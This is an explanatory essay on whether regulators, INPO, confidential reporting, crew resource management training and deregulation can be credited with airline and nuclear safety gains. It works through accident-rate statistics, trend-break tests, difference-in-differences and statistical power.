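# How much credit institutions deserve for safer airlines and nuclear plants

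## The safety gains in airlines and nuclear power, and what it takes to explain them

Serious failures at airlines and nuclear power plants can kill many people or contaminate a region, but both industries have much better safety records than they did fifty years ago. Passengers die far less often per flight, and American reactors shut down unexpectedly far less often than they did around 1980. Many people credit institutions for this: government regulators, an inspection body that the nuclear utilities set up for themselves, confidential reporting of mistakes, and training pilots to challenge one another. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would copy these arrangements, so how much they contributed matters outside the two industries. Their contribution is hard to establish because aircraft, reactors, companies and markets all changed during the same decades.

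### The two records and the claims of credit

Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra estimate that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight fell about 39-fold, from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022 (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). The trend has continued, with IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counting one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

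American nuclear plants had very few serious accidents to reduce, so their recorded gains are mainly in reliability. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), the median plant's capability factor, the share of full output it was in a condition to produce, rose from 62.7 percent in 1980 to 91.1 percent in 2000. This measure is close to the more familiar capacity factor, the share of full output that a plant did produce. Over the same twenty years, the median number of automatic scrams, or rapid emergency shutdowns of a reactor, fell from 7.3 a year to zero.

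Officials disagree about what produced these gains. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety regulator, credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the utilities' inspection body. He says today's high levels of safety and reliability "are possible because of what INPO does." INPO executive Jeff Place gives utility teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* attributes the reduction in risk to changes in the NRC's regulation.

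In aviation, too, several organizations claim credit for the safety gains. In *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the US aviation safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), attributes a 95 percent fall in US airline deaths per passenger over twenty years to its own evolving oversight. The Air Line Pilots Association's *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety* holds that pilots and carriers largely drove the change. The council president of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, sees "ICAO's leadership of decades of collaboration" in the latest results.

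None of these statements includes an estimate of how much the institution it credits contributed. Researchers who have studied the overall figures tend to credit many factors. Barnett acknowledges, in MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*, that his figures do not show what caused the trend. Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, list more reliable engines, ground proximity warnings, flight simulators, better weather forecasting, air traffic management and the investigation of past accidents, among other things.

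Three questions often run together in this debate:

- Did safety improve?
- Did institutions as a group help, beyond what better machines and longer experience would have brought?
- How much did one named institution add, given everything else that was in place?

Barnett's numbers show that flying became safer. Nieh's remark is about how much one institution, INPO, contributed. An improving overall safety record is weak evidence of that contribution, because the record would improve whether INPO had done a great deal or rather little.

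### The institutions and what changed around them

In aviation, the FAA writes and enforces the rules. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976, collects confidential incident reports from pilots and other aviation workers. Crew resource management (CRM) trains crews to communicate, share decisions and speak up in the cockpit. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint government and industry group, uses accident data to select safety measures, which airlines adopt voluntarily.

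In nuclear power, the NRC licenses and inspects reactors and can compel compliance. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO as a nongovernmental, not-for-profit corporation that the utilities established in 1979. INPO inspects and rates its members' plants. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which formed after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, runs peer reviews internationally.

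INPO was created because of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the Unit 2 reactor stopped, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open, but control room instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators didn't know that cooling water was escaping as steam. No instrument showed the water level over the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the cooling system, which looked high. They turned off the coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate, and cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted. The NRC puts the average dose to the two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest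 X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects.

Faulty equipment, poor design and human error all contributed to the Three Mile Island accident, and the response was similarly broad. The NRC's list of major changes after the accident has twelve entries. They include stricter equipment requirements, new operator training and staffing rules, at least two resident inspectors at every plant, a stronger enforcement office and wider use of risk assessment. The founding of INPO is part of one entry.

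The table below lists the reforms alongside the other large changes of the period. Even the dates need care, because the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants* puts INPO's formation in 1980, not 1979.

| Date | Industry | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Airlines | Jets replace propeller airliners on main routes | Technology |
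| 1976 | Airlines | NASA begins running ASRS | Institution |
| 1978 | Airlines | Congress deregulates fares and routes | Market |
| March 1979 | Nuclear | Three Mile Island accident | Accident |
| 1979 | Nuclear | Utilities found INPO | Institution |
| 1979 onward | Nuclear | NRC tightens rules on equipment, training and inspection | Regulation |
| From about 1980 | Airlines | Airlines introduce CRM training | Institution |
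| 1980s | Nuclear | Plants make wider use of probabilistic risk assessment | Method |
| 1997 | Airlines | FAA and industry form CAST | Institution |
| Late 1990s | Airlines | FAA starts non-punitive voluntary reporting programs | Institution |
| Late 1990s onward | Nuclear | Utilities sell reactors to companies that sell power at market prices | Market |
| 2000 | Nuclear | NRC starts its Reactor Oversight Process | Regulation |
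| 2015 | Airlines | FAA requires safety management systems at scheduled airlines | Regulation |

The changes came in clusters. ASRS, deregulation and CRM reached American airlines within about five years of one another, and INPO began at the same time as the NRC's overhaul. Ideas also passed between the industries, so it is risky to treat them as independent cases. SPE's *Origins of HOP in the Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2024), a slide presentation, lists United Airlines' 1981 CRM program among the influences on nuclear plants.

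### Counting accidents, and choosing a divisor

Any safety comparison needs an accident rate, which is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity that could have caused an accident. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 19 accidents on US airlines in 1980 and 36 in 1995, but airlines flew many more flights in 1995, so the raw counts exaggerate any deterioration.

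Counting accidents per flight hour rather than per flight can change the trend. In the Boeing figures that Oster and colleagues reproduce, cruise takes up 57 percent of the time on a typical ninety-minute flight but accounts for 11 percent of fatal accidents, so most of the danger is near the ground. If airlines flew longer routes, accidents per flight hour would fall even if each takeoff and landing were just as risky as before.

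The choice of numerator also matters. Barnett (2019), in *World Airline Safety*, objects to dividing passengers killed by passengers carried, because when a Boeing 737 hits a mountain and kills everyone aboard, the implications for safety are the same whether the plane was full or one-third full. Different measures can also move in opposite directions. In 2025, by ICAO's count, fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4 while deaths rose from 296 to 387. By IATA's count, fatal accidents rose from 7 to 8. ICAO's figures cover scheduled flights, whereas IATA's include other commercial operations, such as chartered humanitarian missions and repositioning flights, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

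### Working out what would have happened anyway

If an institution made an industry safer, the industry's safety record would have been worse without it. Nobody can observe that hypothetical record, so every study has to use a substitute for it.

A before-and-after comparison uses the past as its baseline, so it can make an institution appear responsible for a decline that had already begun. Suppose an airline industry has 20, 18, 16 and 14 accidents per million flights in four successive years. An inspection body then opens, and the rates in the next four years are 12, 10, 8 and 6. The average falls from 17 to 9, which makes the inspectors appear to have cut the accident rate by almost half. But the rate was already falling by 2 a year before they arrived, and it kept falling at the same pace. If that trend would have continued without them, the inspectors added nothing.

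US airline accidents fell from 90 in 1960 to 37 in 1975, the year before ASRS began. A study that compared the 1960s with the 1980s would therefore credit the reporting system with an improvement that came before it. A better test is to look for a trend break, a lasting change in the level or slope of the series at the date of the reform. This works best for a rule that takes effect everywhere on one day. Training that spreads from airline to airline over a decade may change the trend too gradually to date.

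Even a clear break in the trend may be due to a confounder, something that changed alongside the institution and could have produced the same improvement. The NRC's new rules, for example, came in alongside INPO. The makeup of the industry can also be a confounder. *U.S. nuclear capacity factors* (Gallier, 2025) tracks a median that covered 53 reactors in 1980–1982, 104 at its peak and 92 in 2022–2024. A median can rise because plants run better, because good new plants join, or because bad old ones close. At least for the NRC's indicators since 2000, the Nuclear Energy Institute found that leaving out closed plants barely changed the averages.

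Researchers therefore look for a comparison group of operators that the institution did not cover, but it is hard to find ones that are otherwise similar. In 2025, airlines on the registry of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and airlines off it had 2.55. The audit may well help, but airlines with newer fleets and stronger home regulators may also find it easier to join the registry, and they would probably have had fewer accidents even without the audit.

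Difference-in-differences deals with a fixed gap of this kind by comparing changes instead of levels:

effect = (after − before, with the reform) − (after − before, without it)

In the invented industry's example, if airlines in a neighboring country with no inspection body went from an average of 21 accidents per million flights to 13, the estimated effect of the inspection body would be (9 − 17) − (13 − 21) = 0. If the neighbors' average had fallen only to 16, the estimate would be −3, or three accidents avoided per million flights.

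The method assumes that without the reform both groups would have moved in parallel, but they can move in parallel in absolute terms and not in percentages. A fall of 8 from 17 is 47 percent, while a fall of 8 from 21 is 38 percent, so the same figures can show no effect in absolute terms and a benefit in percentages. INPO presents a more basic problem because every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so there are no American non-members to compare.

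Regression to the mean can also mislead, even without a trend. Unusually bad or good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. ICAO (2025) reported 72 airline deaths in 2023 and 296 in 2024; part of that increase may reflect good luck in 2023. Reformers usually act after bad years, so regression to the mean tends to make their reforms look more effective than they were. If a regulator sends extra inspectors to the plant with the worst score of the year, the score will probably improve the next year even if the inspectors accomplish nothing.

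### Too few accidents

All of these methods rely on counting events, and success has made those events rare. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 fatal or aircraft-destroying accidents on US airlines in 23 years, about 2.8 a year. If the underlying risk had been constant and the accidents independent, any given year would have had a more than one in five chance of one accident or none.

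The same arithmetic shows how many years of data a study would need to detect a reform's effect. If the starting rate is 2.8 accidents a year, detecting a reform that halved it would take eight or nine years of data before the reform and as many after. Detecting a cut of a fifth would take more than sixty years on each side, with nothing else changing in the meantime. These figures use a common rough test for ruling out luck, which requires the difference between the two periods to be twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation).

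It is much easier to show that flying became safer than to divide the credit. US airlines had 71 fatal accidents in 1983–2000 and 23 in 2001–2017, according to official figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. Luck cannot plausibly explain a drop that large, but any one program could have contributed substantially without its effect being distinguishable from random variation. Deaths vary even more than accidents. Worldwide, 12 people died in airline accidents in 2017 and 473 in 2018, according to MIT News' account of Barnett's data.

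Nuclear power is the extreme case. American commercial reactors had one partial meltdown on the scale of Three Mile Island before INPO existed and have had none since, which is too few for any statistical method to show much. Oster and colleagues quote the safety researcher Lofquist on the general problem that when nothing happens, nobody knows whether the safety processes worked or people were lucky.

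Researchers therefore use substitute measures, events that are common enough to count and could plausibly lead to an accident. In aviation these are incidents such as near-collisions. In nuclear power they are scrams, unplanned outages and capacity factors. But incident reports can increase either because flying has become more dangerous or because pilots have become more willing to report. The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that a well-run plant is a safe plant, and cites NRC risk models in which the risk at a range of representative plants fell by a factor of 3 to 7. Those models use equipment reliability and the frequency of disruptions as inputs, so better operating figures lower the estimated risk, but the models cannot independently confirm that accidents became less likely by that amount.

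Plant owners also have a financial incentive to prevent shutdowns, with or without inspections. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs a plant roughly $10 million. The incentive is stronger when the plant has to sell its power at market prices.

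## US airline accident rates before and after reforms

Airline deregulation has a clearer date than most American aviation reforms. In 1978 Congress began to end federal control of fares and routes. Critics feared that airlines competing on price would spend less on maintenance and training, so economists examined whether the trend in accidents changed around that year. ASRS began two years before deregulation and CRM training about two years after it, so a change in accident rates around 1980 could be due to any of the three. If rates did not change, a benefit from one could have offset harm from another.

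### The search for a break in 1978

The usual test draws a trend line through the logarithm of the accident rate and allows the line to shift at the date of the reform:

log(accident rate) = a + b × year + c × after + d × after × (year − 1978)

Here "after" equals 0 until the reform and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the existing trend, c is a sudden change in level, and d is a change in slope. Logarithms suit a rate that falls by a steady percentage because they turn the decline into a straight line. If b is −0.07, the accident rate was falling by about 7 percent a year before the reform. A c of −0.20 would mean an immediate drop of 18 percent, and a d of −0.03 would mean the rate began falling about 3 percentage points a year faster.

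In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) ran this kind of regression on accidents per departure at large US airlines from 1955 to 1990. She tested for a step change in 1978 and, in a separate version, for an effect of the time since deregulation. Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. She also fitted a trend to the 1955–1977 data alone. Later accident rates stayed close to it, though those for 1987–1990 were slightly above. According to *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage 1999), Kanafani and Keeler had run a similar regression on deaths per passenger mile and also found no break. Savage repeated both regressions with data up to 1996 and reached the same conclusion.

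These results rule out a dramatic worsening, but they are weaker evidence that nothing changed. A step term measures a jump, so it can miss a decline that gradually flattens out. Comparing simple averages can miss it too. Rose reports that the average accident rate was 54 percent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. But if the rate had fallen by 8 percent a year until 1980 and then stopped falling, the second average would still have been almost half the first, because the second decade started from a much lower rate.

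### The plateau after 1980

Savage also looked at the record decade by decade and came to a less comfortable reading. His figures for large airlines give the average change per year:

| Decade | Accidents per departure | Fatal accidents per departure | Passenger deaths per passenger mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | −0.4% | −2.2% | −3.7% |
| 1960s | −5.6% | −3.9% | −14.1% |
| 1970s | −8.2% | −7.9% | −7.4% |
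| 1980s | −2.1% | +0.6% | −16.4% |
| 1990s, to 1996 | +0.8% | −13.4% | +32.8% |

The last two death figures are erratic because five very deadly crashes happened in 1994–1996. Over the 1980s and 1990s, deaths per passenger mile declined by 4.3 percent a year.

Accidents per departure fell by about three-quarters over the 1960s and 1970s. They fell by less than a fifth in the 1980s and did not fall at all in the early 1990s. Savage extended the 1960–1978 trend line and found that actual accident rates leveled off and ended up well above it.

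Savage and Rose reached different results partly because their trend lines start in different years. The accident rate barely fell in the late 1950s, so a line that begins in 1955 is shallower than one that begins in 1960. In a smooth series built from Savage's decade averages, a line through 1955–1977 falls by about 5.5 percent a year and a line through 1960–1978 by about 6.7 percent. The series rises above the steeper line around 1982 and above the shallower one around 1987, which is when Rose's accident rates moved above her trend. Her data may therefore contain the same plateau but end too soon after it began for a regression to detect it.

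Savage's explanation is that safety technology stopped advancing. He credits jets and better air traffic control with the great improvement of the 1960s. According to Boeing figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, fatal accidents on commercial jets fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than 5 in 1969. But Savage thought the American system of 1996 closely resembled that of 1980. Air traffic controllers used the same technology, and Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still the backbone of the domestic fleet.

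Critics of deregulation could answer that price competition had left the airlines short of money for new equipment. Savage doubts this, because the existing jets were so successful that airlines would probably have kept them anyway, and falling fuel prices gave them less reason to replace them. The government, not the airlines, was responsible for the failed attempts to modernize air traffic control.

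### What the plateau means for ASRS and CRM

The rapid decline in accidents per departure ended just as ASRS and CRM arrived, so it is hard to credit those programs with the long decline, most of which came before them. The plateau also limits how large their early effect on total accidents could have been. Large US airlines had roughly 20 accidents a year in the 1980s. If a program had halved that number within a few years, the drop would be clear from comparing the five years before the program with the five years after, but a cut of a fifth could have gone unnoticed.

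That limit holds only if nothing else was pushing accidents up, and in the 1980s several things could have been. Savage reports that departures rose by 44 percent between 1978 and 1987, although no major airport had opened since 1973. The government fired most of its air traffic controllers after an illegal strike in 1981 and had not fully replaced them by 1987. The number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. ASRS and CRM may have prevented a rise in accidents, but it is equally possible that these pressures mattered little and there was no rise to prevent.

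The choice of measure matters as well, because passengers' risk of death continued to fall. Savage puts deaths per passenger mile in the mid-1990s at half the 1980 level. Some of that drop reflects longer trips, since the average trip grew from 825 to 990 miles after 1978. Adjusted for this, deaths per trip fell by roughly 40 percent. The average accident also became less deadly, killing 80 percent of the passengers aboard in the 1950s but under 40 percent by the 1990s.

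Better crew communication might well prevent the worst accidents without changing the number of minor ones, so the plateau does not show that crew resource management (CRM) failed. But fatal accidents per departure did not fall in the 1980s either. They fell sharply in the early 1990s, which is consistent with CRM training taking a decade to spread but also with many other explanations, and there were only a few fatal accidents a year.

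### Deregulation's effects beneath the average

A stable industry average can hide changes in which airlines are flying. In a study Rose describes, Barnett and Higgins calculated that the risk of death on a US domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–1978 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–1986. They found a risk of 1 in 11.8 million on airlines that had existed before deregulation and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones.

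These figures imply that the new airlines flew about 5 percent of flights but accounted for about 40 percent of the risk. If every airline had been as safe as the established ones, safety would have improved almost fivefold. This evidence suggests that deregulation slowed the decline in risk but did not reverse it. A regression on the industry total can easily miss this kind of harm.

However, the finding rests on very few accidents. Only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, and each had one fatal accident. Studies of all accidents, which are more numerous, mostly found no such gap. Kanafani and Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones in 1982–1985 and could not show that the new ones had more accidents, worse inspection results or lower maintenance spending. But Savage's own quick comparison for 1991–1995 found that new entrants had a 50 percent higher rate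 of accidents and incidents. The results also depend on which airlines count as new, since some "entrants" had flown charters or routes within a single state for decades.

Deregulation could also have harmed safety by putting airlines under financial pressure. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents, particularly at the smaller airlines. In a later paper, she estimated that an operating margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with about 5 percent fewer accidents, and more than 15 percent fewer fatal ones, the following year. Savage points out that three-quarters of her data came from before deregulation. Richer airlines may have bought the safer second-generation jets sooner, so the link could reflect differences in aircraft rather than corner-cutting.

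Savage estimated that deregulation caused 9 to 12 additional airline deaths a year, through new entrants, weak finances and the use of commuter aircraft instead of jets on small routes. He weighed these against an estimated 200 to 300 road deaths avoided each year because cheaper flights drew people out of their cars. Both estimates depend on a chain of assumptions, but the gap between them is wide. A reform can make flying slightly riskier and still make travel safer overall, and airline accident rates would not include the road deaths avoided.

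### American airlines since the 1990s

Fatal accidents have since become much rarer, while accidents of all kinds have not. Adding up the annual figures in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* gives these rates for large US airlines:

| Period | Accidents per million departures | Fatal accidents per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1996 | 3.29 | 0.48 |
| 1997–2001 | 4.58 | 0.29 |
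| 2002–2010 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

The rate for all accidents was the same in the 2000s as in the early 1990s, but the rate for fatal accidents was two-thirds lower. The middle row is harder to interpret because in 1997 the government moved aircraft with 10 or more seats into the large-airline category, which makes comparisons across that year unreliable, though the overall rate had already jumped in 1995. The middle row also includes the four airliners hijacked on September 11, 2001. Without them, its fatal accident rate would be 0.22.

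Counts from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, show the same pattern over a longer period. The Flight Safety Foundation reports from these counts that 12.5 percent of airline accidents were fatal in 1983–2000 and 4.1 percent in 2001–2017. Those percentages imply about 570 accidents in the earlier period and 560 in the later one. The plateau Savage noticed therefore lasted much longer than he could have known. There were 3.47 accidents per million departures in 1980 and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, 3.11 in 2014.

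An institution that deserves credit for the gains since the 1990s must therefore have prevented the deadliest accidents, or made accidents more survivable, without much reducing the total number of accidents. CAST and the FAA's voluntary reporting programs both began in the late 1990s, while airlines were installing better warning equipment. Because these changes overlapped, a break in the trend at that time cannot show which of them caused it, just as a break around 1980 could not separate the effects of ASRS, CRM and deregulation.

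US airlines had no passenger deaths in seven of the ten years to 2020, according to the NTSB's *U.S. Civil Aviation Fatalities and Flight Activity Decreased in 2020* (2021). The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* also records none on scheduled airlines in 2024. In January 2025, an American Eagle airliner collided with an Army helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the airliner (Fortune, 2025).

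The tables in the NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* run only to 2023, so the closest available rate for 2025 is IATA's for airlines registered in North America. It was 1.68 accidents per million flights, against a five-year average of 1.33. That is 16 accidents, compared with 12 in an average year, a difference well within ordinary variation. One accident, even a catastrophe like the collision, cannot show whether the underlying risk has changed.

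### The worldwide trend

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's worldwide series covers a longer period than Savage's and uses a different measure, the risk of death per passenger boarding. MIT News lists this risk for six periods. The annual rates of improvement below are measured between the midpoints of successive periods, because the last period is only five years long.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Improvement on previous period | Average fall per year |
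|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times | 7.3% |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times | 5.4% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times | 7.0% |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times | 10.2% |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times | 7.1% |

Worldwide deaths per boarding never levelled off, though they fell most slowly between 1978–1987 and 1988–1997. This does not contradict Savage, who found a plateau in American accidents of all kinds. Deaths per boarding can fall because accidents become rarer, because more people survive them, or because more of the world's flying takes place in safer countries. The worldwide figures also include deliberate attacks on aircraft, so better airport security could account for some of the improvement.

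Barnett suggests to MIT News that the decline came from a combination of collision avoidance equipment, extensive training, and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB. He does not estimate how much each contributed. The steadiness of the decline makes that harder to estimate, because dozens of measures introduced in different countries at different times could together produce a smooth trend in which no single measure stands out.

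The risk appears to have stayed near its 2018–2022 level in more recent years. ICAO counted 65 deaths per billion passengers in 2024 (1 in 15.4 million) and 78 in 2025 (1 in 12.8 million). One crash caused 260 of the 387 deaths in 2025, and without it the risk would have been about 1 in 39 million. Because one crash can change the annual figure this much, two years of data are too few to show whether the long decline has slowed.

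Worldwide, as in the United States, accidents of all kinds have fallen much more slowly than deaths. IATA (2026) reports an average of 1.31 accidents per million flights for 2016–2025 and 1.27 for 2021–2025. Inflation probably hides some of the improvement. IATA counts an accident if the damage costs more than $1 million or 10 percent of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, and it has not raised the $1 million threshold since 2005. As repairs have become more expensive, less serious accidents have entered the count.

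### How long it takes to detect a halving

Rose analyzed individual airlines using all accidents, not just fatal ones, because the average airline in her sample had only one fatal accident every six years. Even across the whole industry, fatal accidents are so rare that a large improvement in their rate can be hard to detect.

Suppose that a reform truly halves fatal accidents on US airlines from 3 a year to 1.5. Five years of data on each side would be expected to contain 15 accidents before and 7.5 after. For rare, independent events, the variance of a count is equal to its expected value, so the difference between the two counts has a standard error of √(15 + 7.5), or 4.7. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives the z-score:

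z = (15 − 7.5) / √(15 + 7.5) ≈ 1.6

That is below the usual threshold of about 2, so this reform would probably appear to have had no significant effect. With ten years of data on each side, the expected counts would be 30 accidents before the reform and 15 after, for a z-score of about 2.2.

Actual counts will differ from expected ones, so even a study with ten years of data on each side of the reform could miss the halving. Its chance of detecting it is about 60 percent, compared with roughly one in three for a study with five years on each side. Reaching 80 percent would take nearly 16 years of data on each side, and aircraft, airports and airlines would all have to stay the same throughout.

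Most safety programs also take years to spread. If airlines adopt the reform gradually and the accident rate falls evenly from 3 a year to 1.5 over the decade after its introduction, the expected number of accidents in that decade is 22.5 instead of 15. The z-score drops from 2.2 to about 1.0, and the chance of detecting the reform's effect drops to less than one in five. A researcher would also have to distinguish that effect from the existing decline in worldwide risk, which is 7 percent a year, enough to halve the risk every decade.

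Even deregulation took effect in stages between 1978 and 1983. When a reform has no single date, testing every plausible starting year and keeping the one with the clearest break will often make a chance fluctuation look like a real change. Tests that correct for this search require a z-score of about 3 instead of 2. If fatal accidents suddenly halved from 3 a year to 1.5, a researcher would need 18 years of data on each side of the drop to have a 50% chance of detecting it at that threshold.

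## Crew resource management training

Airlines adopted CRM gradually, so researchers have mostly studied what pilots think of the training, how they behave afterwards and which errors still cause accidents, rather than accident totals. The US military and some helicopter companies, which have more accidents than airlines, also compared their accident records before and after adopting CRM.

### What the training is meant to change

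CRM grew out of accidents in which experienced crews mismanaged situations they had the skill to handle. On December 28, 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb of Portland, Oregon, while its crew was preoccupied with a landing gear problem. Alan Diehl, whose 1991 paper is reprinted in *Workshop on Aeronautical Decision Making (ADM)* (Adams and Adams, 1992), investigated that crash for the NTSB and drafted the first recommendation that US airlines adopt CRM. KLM was already developing a leadership course for captains after the 1977 Tenerife disaster, when one of its 747s struck another airline's 747 on the runway. *Whither CRM* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) traces the concept to a 1979 NASA workshop.

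The courses cover communication, leadership, decision making, workload and stress. One lesson Diehl describes is to avoid excessive courtesy. A copilot who sees the captain flying too low on the approach should say so without softening it to "a little low." After the classroom, most programs put crews through a realistic simulator flight and then review a video of how they worked together.

Failure to speak up was common. In a British survey of 249 airline pilots, 40 percent of the copilots admitted that on several occasions they had not told the captain their doubts about the flight's safety. Robert Alkov, a psychologist at the Naval Safety Center, found poor coordination or communication in 100 of 304 serious Navy and Marine Corps helicopter mishaps from 1980 to 1990.

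Alkov also tested whether differences in rank make a crew more dangerous, as CRM's founders believed. In the results in Adams and Adams, helicopter crews whose pilots were of equal rank had 2.81 serious aircrew-error mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. The rate was 3.40 for pilots one rank apart and 3.45 for those two or more ranks apart. These rates fit the theory, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

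For CRM to prevent crashes, the course has to change what pilots know and believe, they have to act on it in the cockpit, and their actions have to stop errors that would otherwise have caused accidents. Evaluators often sort the evidence with a scheme that the training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick set out in 1976:

| Level | Question | Typical measure for CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Did trainees find the course useful? | Questionnaire after the course |
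| Learning | Did their knowledge or attitudes change? | Tests and attitude surveys |
| Behavior | Do crews work differently? | Observers' ratings of real or simulated flights |
| Results | Is the organization safer? | Accident rates |

### From the classroom to the cockpit

Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001) used these four levels to review 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behavior as intended, but the reviewers could not determine whether organizations became safer. An update, *Does crew resource management training work* (2006), covered 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Trainees still liked the courses, but the results for learning and behavior were mixed and the effect on safety remained unknown.

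*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) statistically pooled 16 studies. It found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. It did not include accidents in the analysis.

Average effects can hide trainees whose attitudes worsened. *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training* (Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues, 1990) compared pilots' answers to a 25-item attitude questionnaire before and after a CRM seminar. Attitudes to communication and coordination worsened for 2.8 percent of trainees at one airline and 10.9 percent at the Military Airlift Command, the Air Force's transport arm. For attitudes to recognizing the effects of stress, the figures were 14.9 and 16.8 percent. These trainees also rated the course less useful and were less likely to expect to change how they flew.

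Helmreich and colleagues suspected that the pilots who reject the training may be the ones who coordinate worst. If so, an average improvement in attitudes would overstate the safety benefit, because those pilots are probably involved in more than their share of coordination failures.

The most rigorous tests of behavior used a related course, aeronautical decision-making training, which teaches judgment to individual pilots. Diehl describes six government-sponsored experiments, mostly with student and private pilots. Observers on seemingly routine flights created situations that invited a bad decision, for example by suggesting a steep maneuver at low altitude. They recorded errors without knowing which pilots had taken the course. Trained pilots made 8 to 46 percent fewer errors, and the more thorough courses reduced errors most. This is good evidence that such training can change behavior,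 at least among inexperienced pilots in small aircraft, but weaker evidence about airline crews, who already have thousands of hours of practice and make far fewer errors.

### Fleets with enough accidents to count

Some airlines pointed to their own falling accident rates as proof that CRM worked. Helmreich and colleagues rejected such claims because a single organization has too few accidents to rule out chance. Military fleets have more, and the best-known accident figures for CRM come from them. Diehl's paper gives these results:

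| Fleet | Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military Airlift Command | Aircraft destroyed | 21 (1981–85) | 10 (1986–90) | −52% |
| Military Airlift Command | Serious operations-related mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | 0.679 (1981–85) | 0.333 (1986–90) | −51% |
| Navy and Marine Corps helicopters | Aircrew-error mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | 7.01 (1986) | 5.05 (1990) | −28% |
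| Navy A-6 and EA-6 jets | Aircrew-error mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | 7.56 (1986) | 1.43 (1990) | −81% |

The web page *CRM Effectiveness* repeats the three percentages as reductions in accidents generally, though the Navy's figures cover only mishaps involving aircrew error. It also attributes the Air Force's entire 51 percent reduction to CRM. Diehl, although a committed advocate of the training, wrote that it was impossible to conclude that CRM was solely responsible.

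The Airlift Command's record is the best of the three because it has a comparison group. The command flew about 700,000 hours a year, so its rates imply roughly 24 serious mishaps in the first five years and 12 in the second. In the rest of the Air Force, which had not yet adopted CRM widely, aircrew-error mishaps fell by 21 percent. If the command's mishaps had fallen by the same percentage, it would have had about 19 in the second period. It had roughly 12, which is 38 percent fewer.

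A 38 percent reduction would still be a large effect, but the counts are small. The drop from 24 to 12 has a z-score of 2.0, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The z-score is only about 1.4 when the 12 is compared with the expected 19.

The comparison also leaves other explanations open. The rest of the Air Force included fighters, which fly very different missions from transports. The Air Force was also upgrading its simulators at the time, which may not have helped every command equally. Diehl adds that the commander's decision to train every crew member may have had other good effects. A general who makes safety a visible priority could also change how units schedule flights or enforce rules, and these figures cannot separate the effects of such changes from those of the course content.

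Much of the Navy helicopters' improvement may have been part of a longer decline. According to *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the Navy and Marine Corps cut their rate of the most serious mishaps from 7.3 per 100,000 flight hours in 1975 to 2.2 in 1995. At that pace, about 6 percent a year, the rate would have fallen by 21 percent between 1986 and 1990 anyway, so CRM would account for little of the 28 percent drop. The comparison is rough because GAO counted only the most serious mishaps and included those from all causes.

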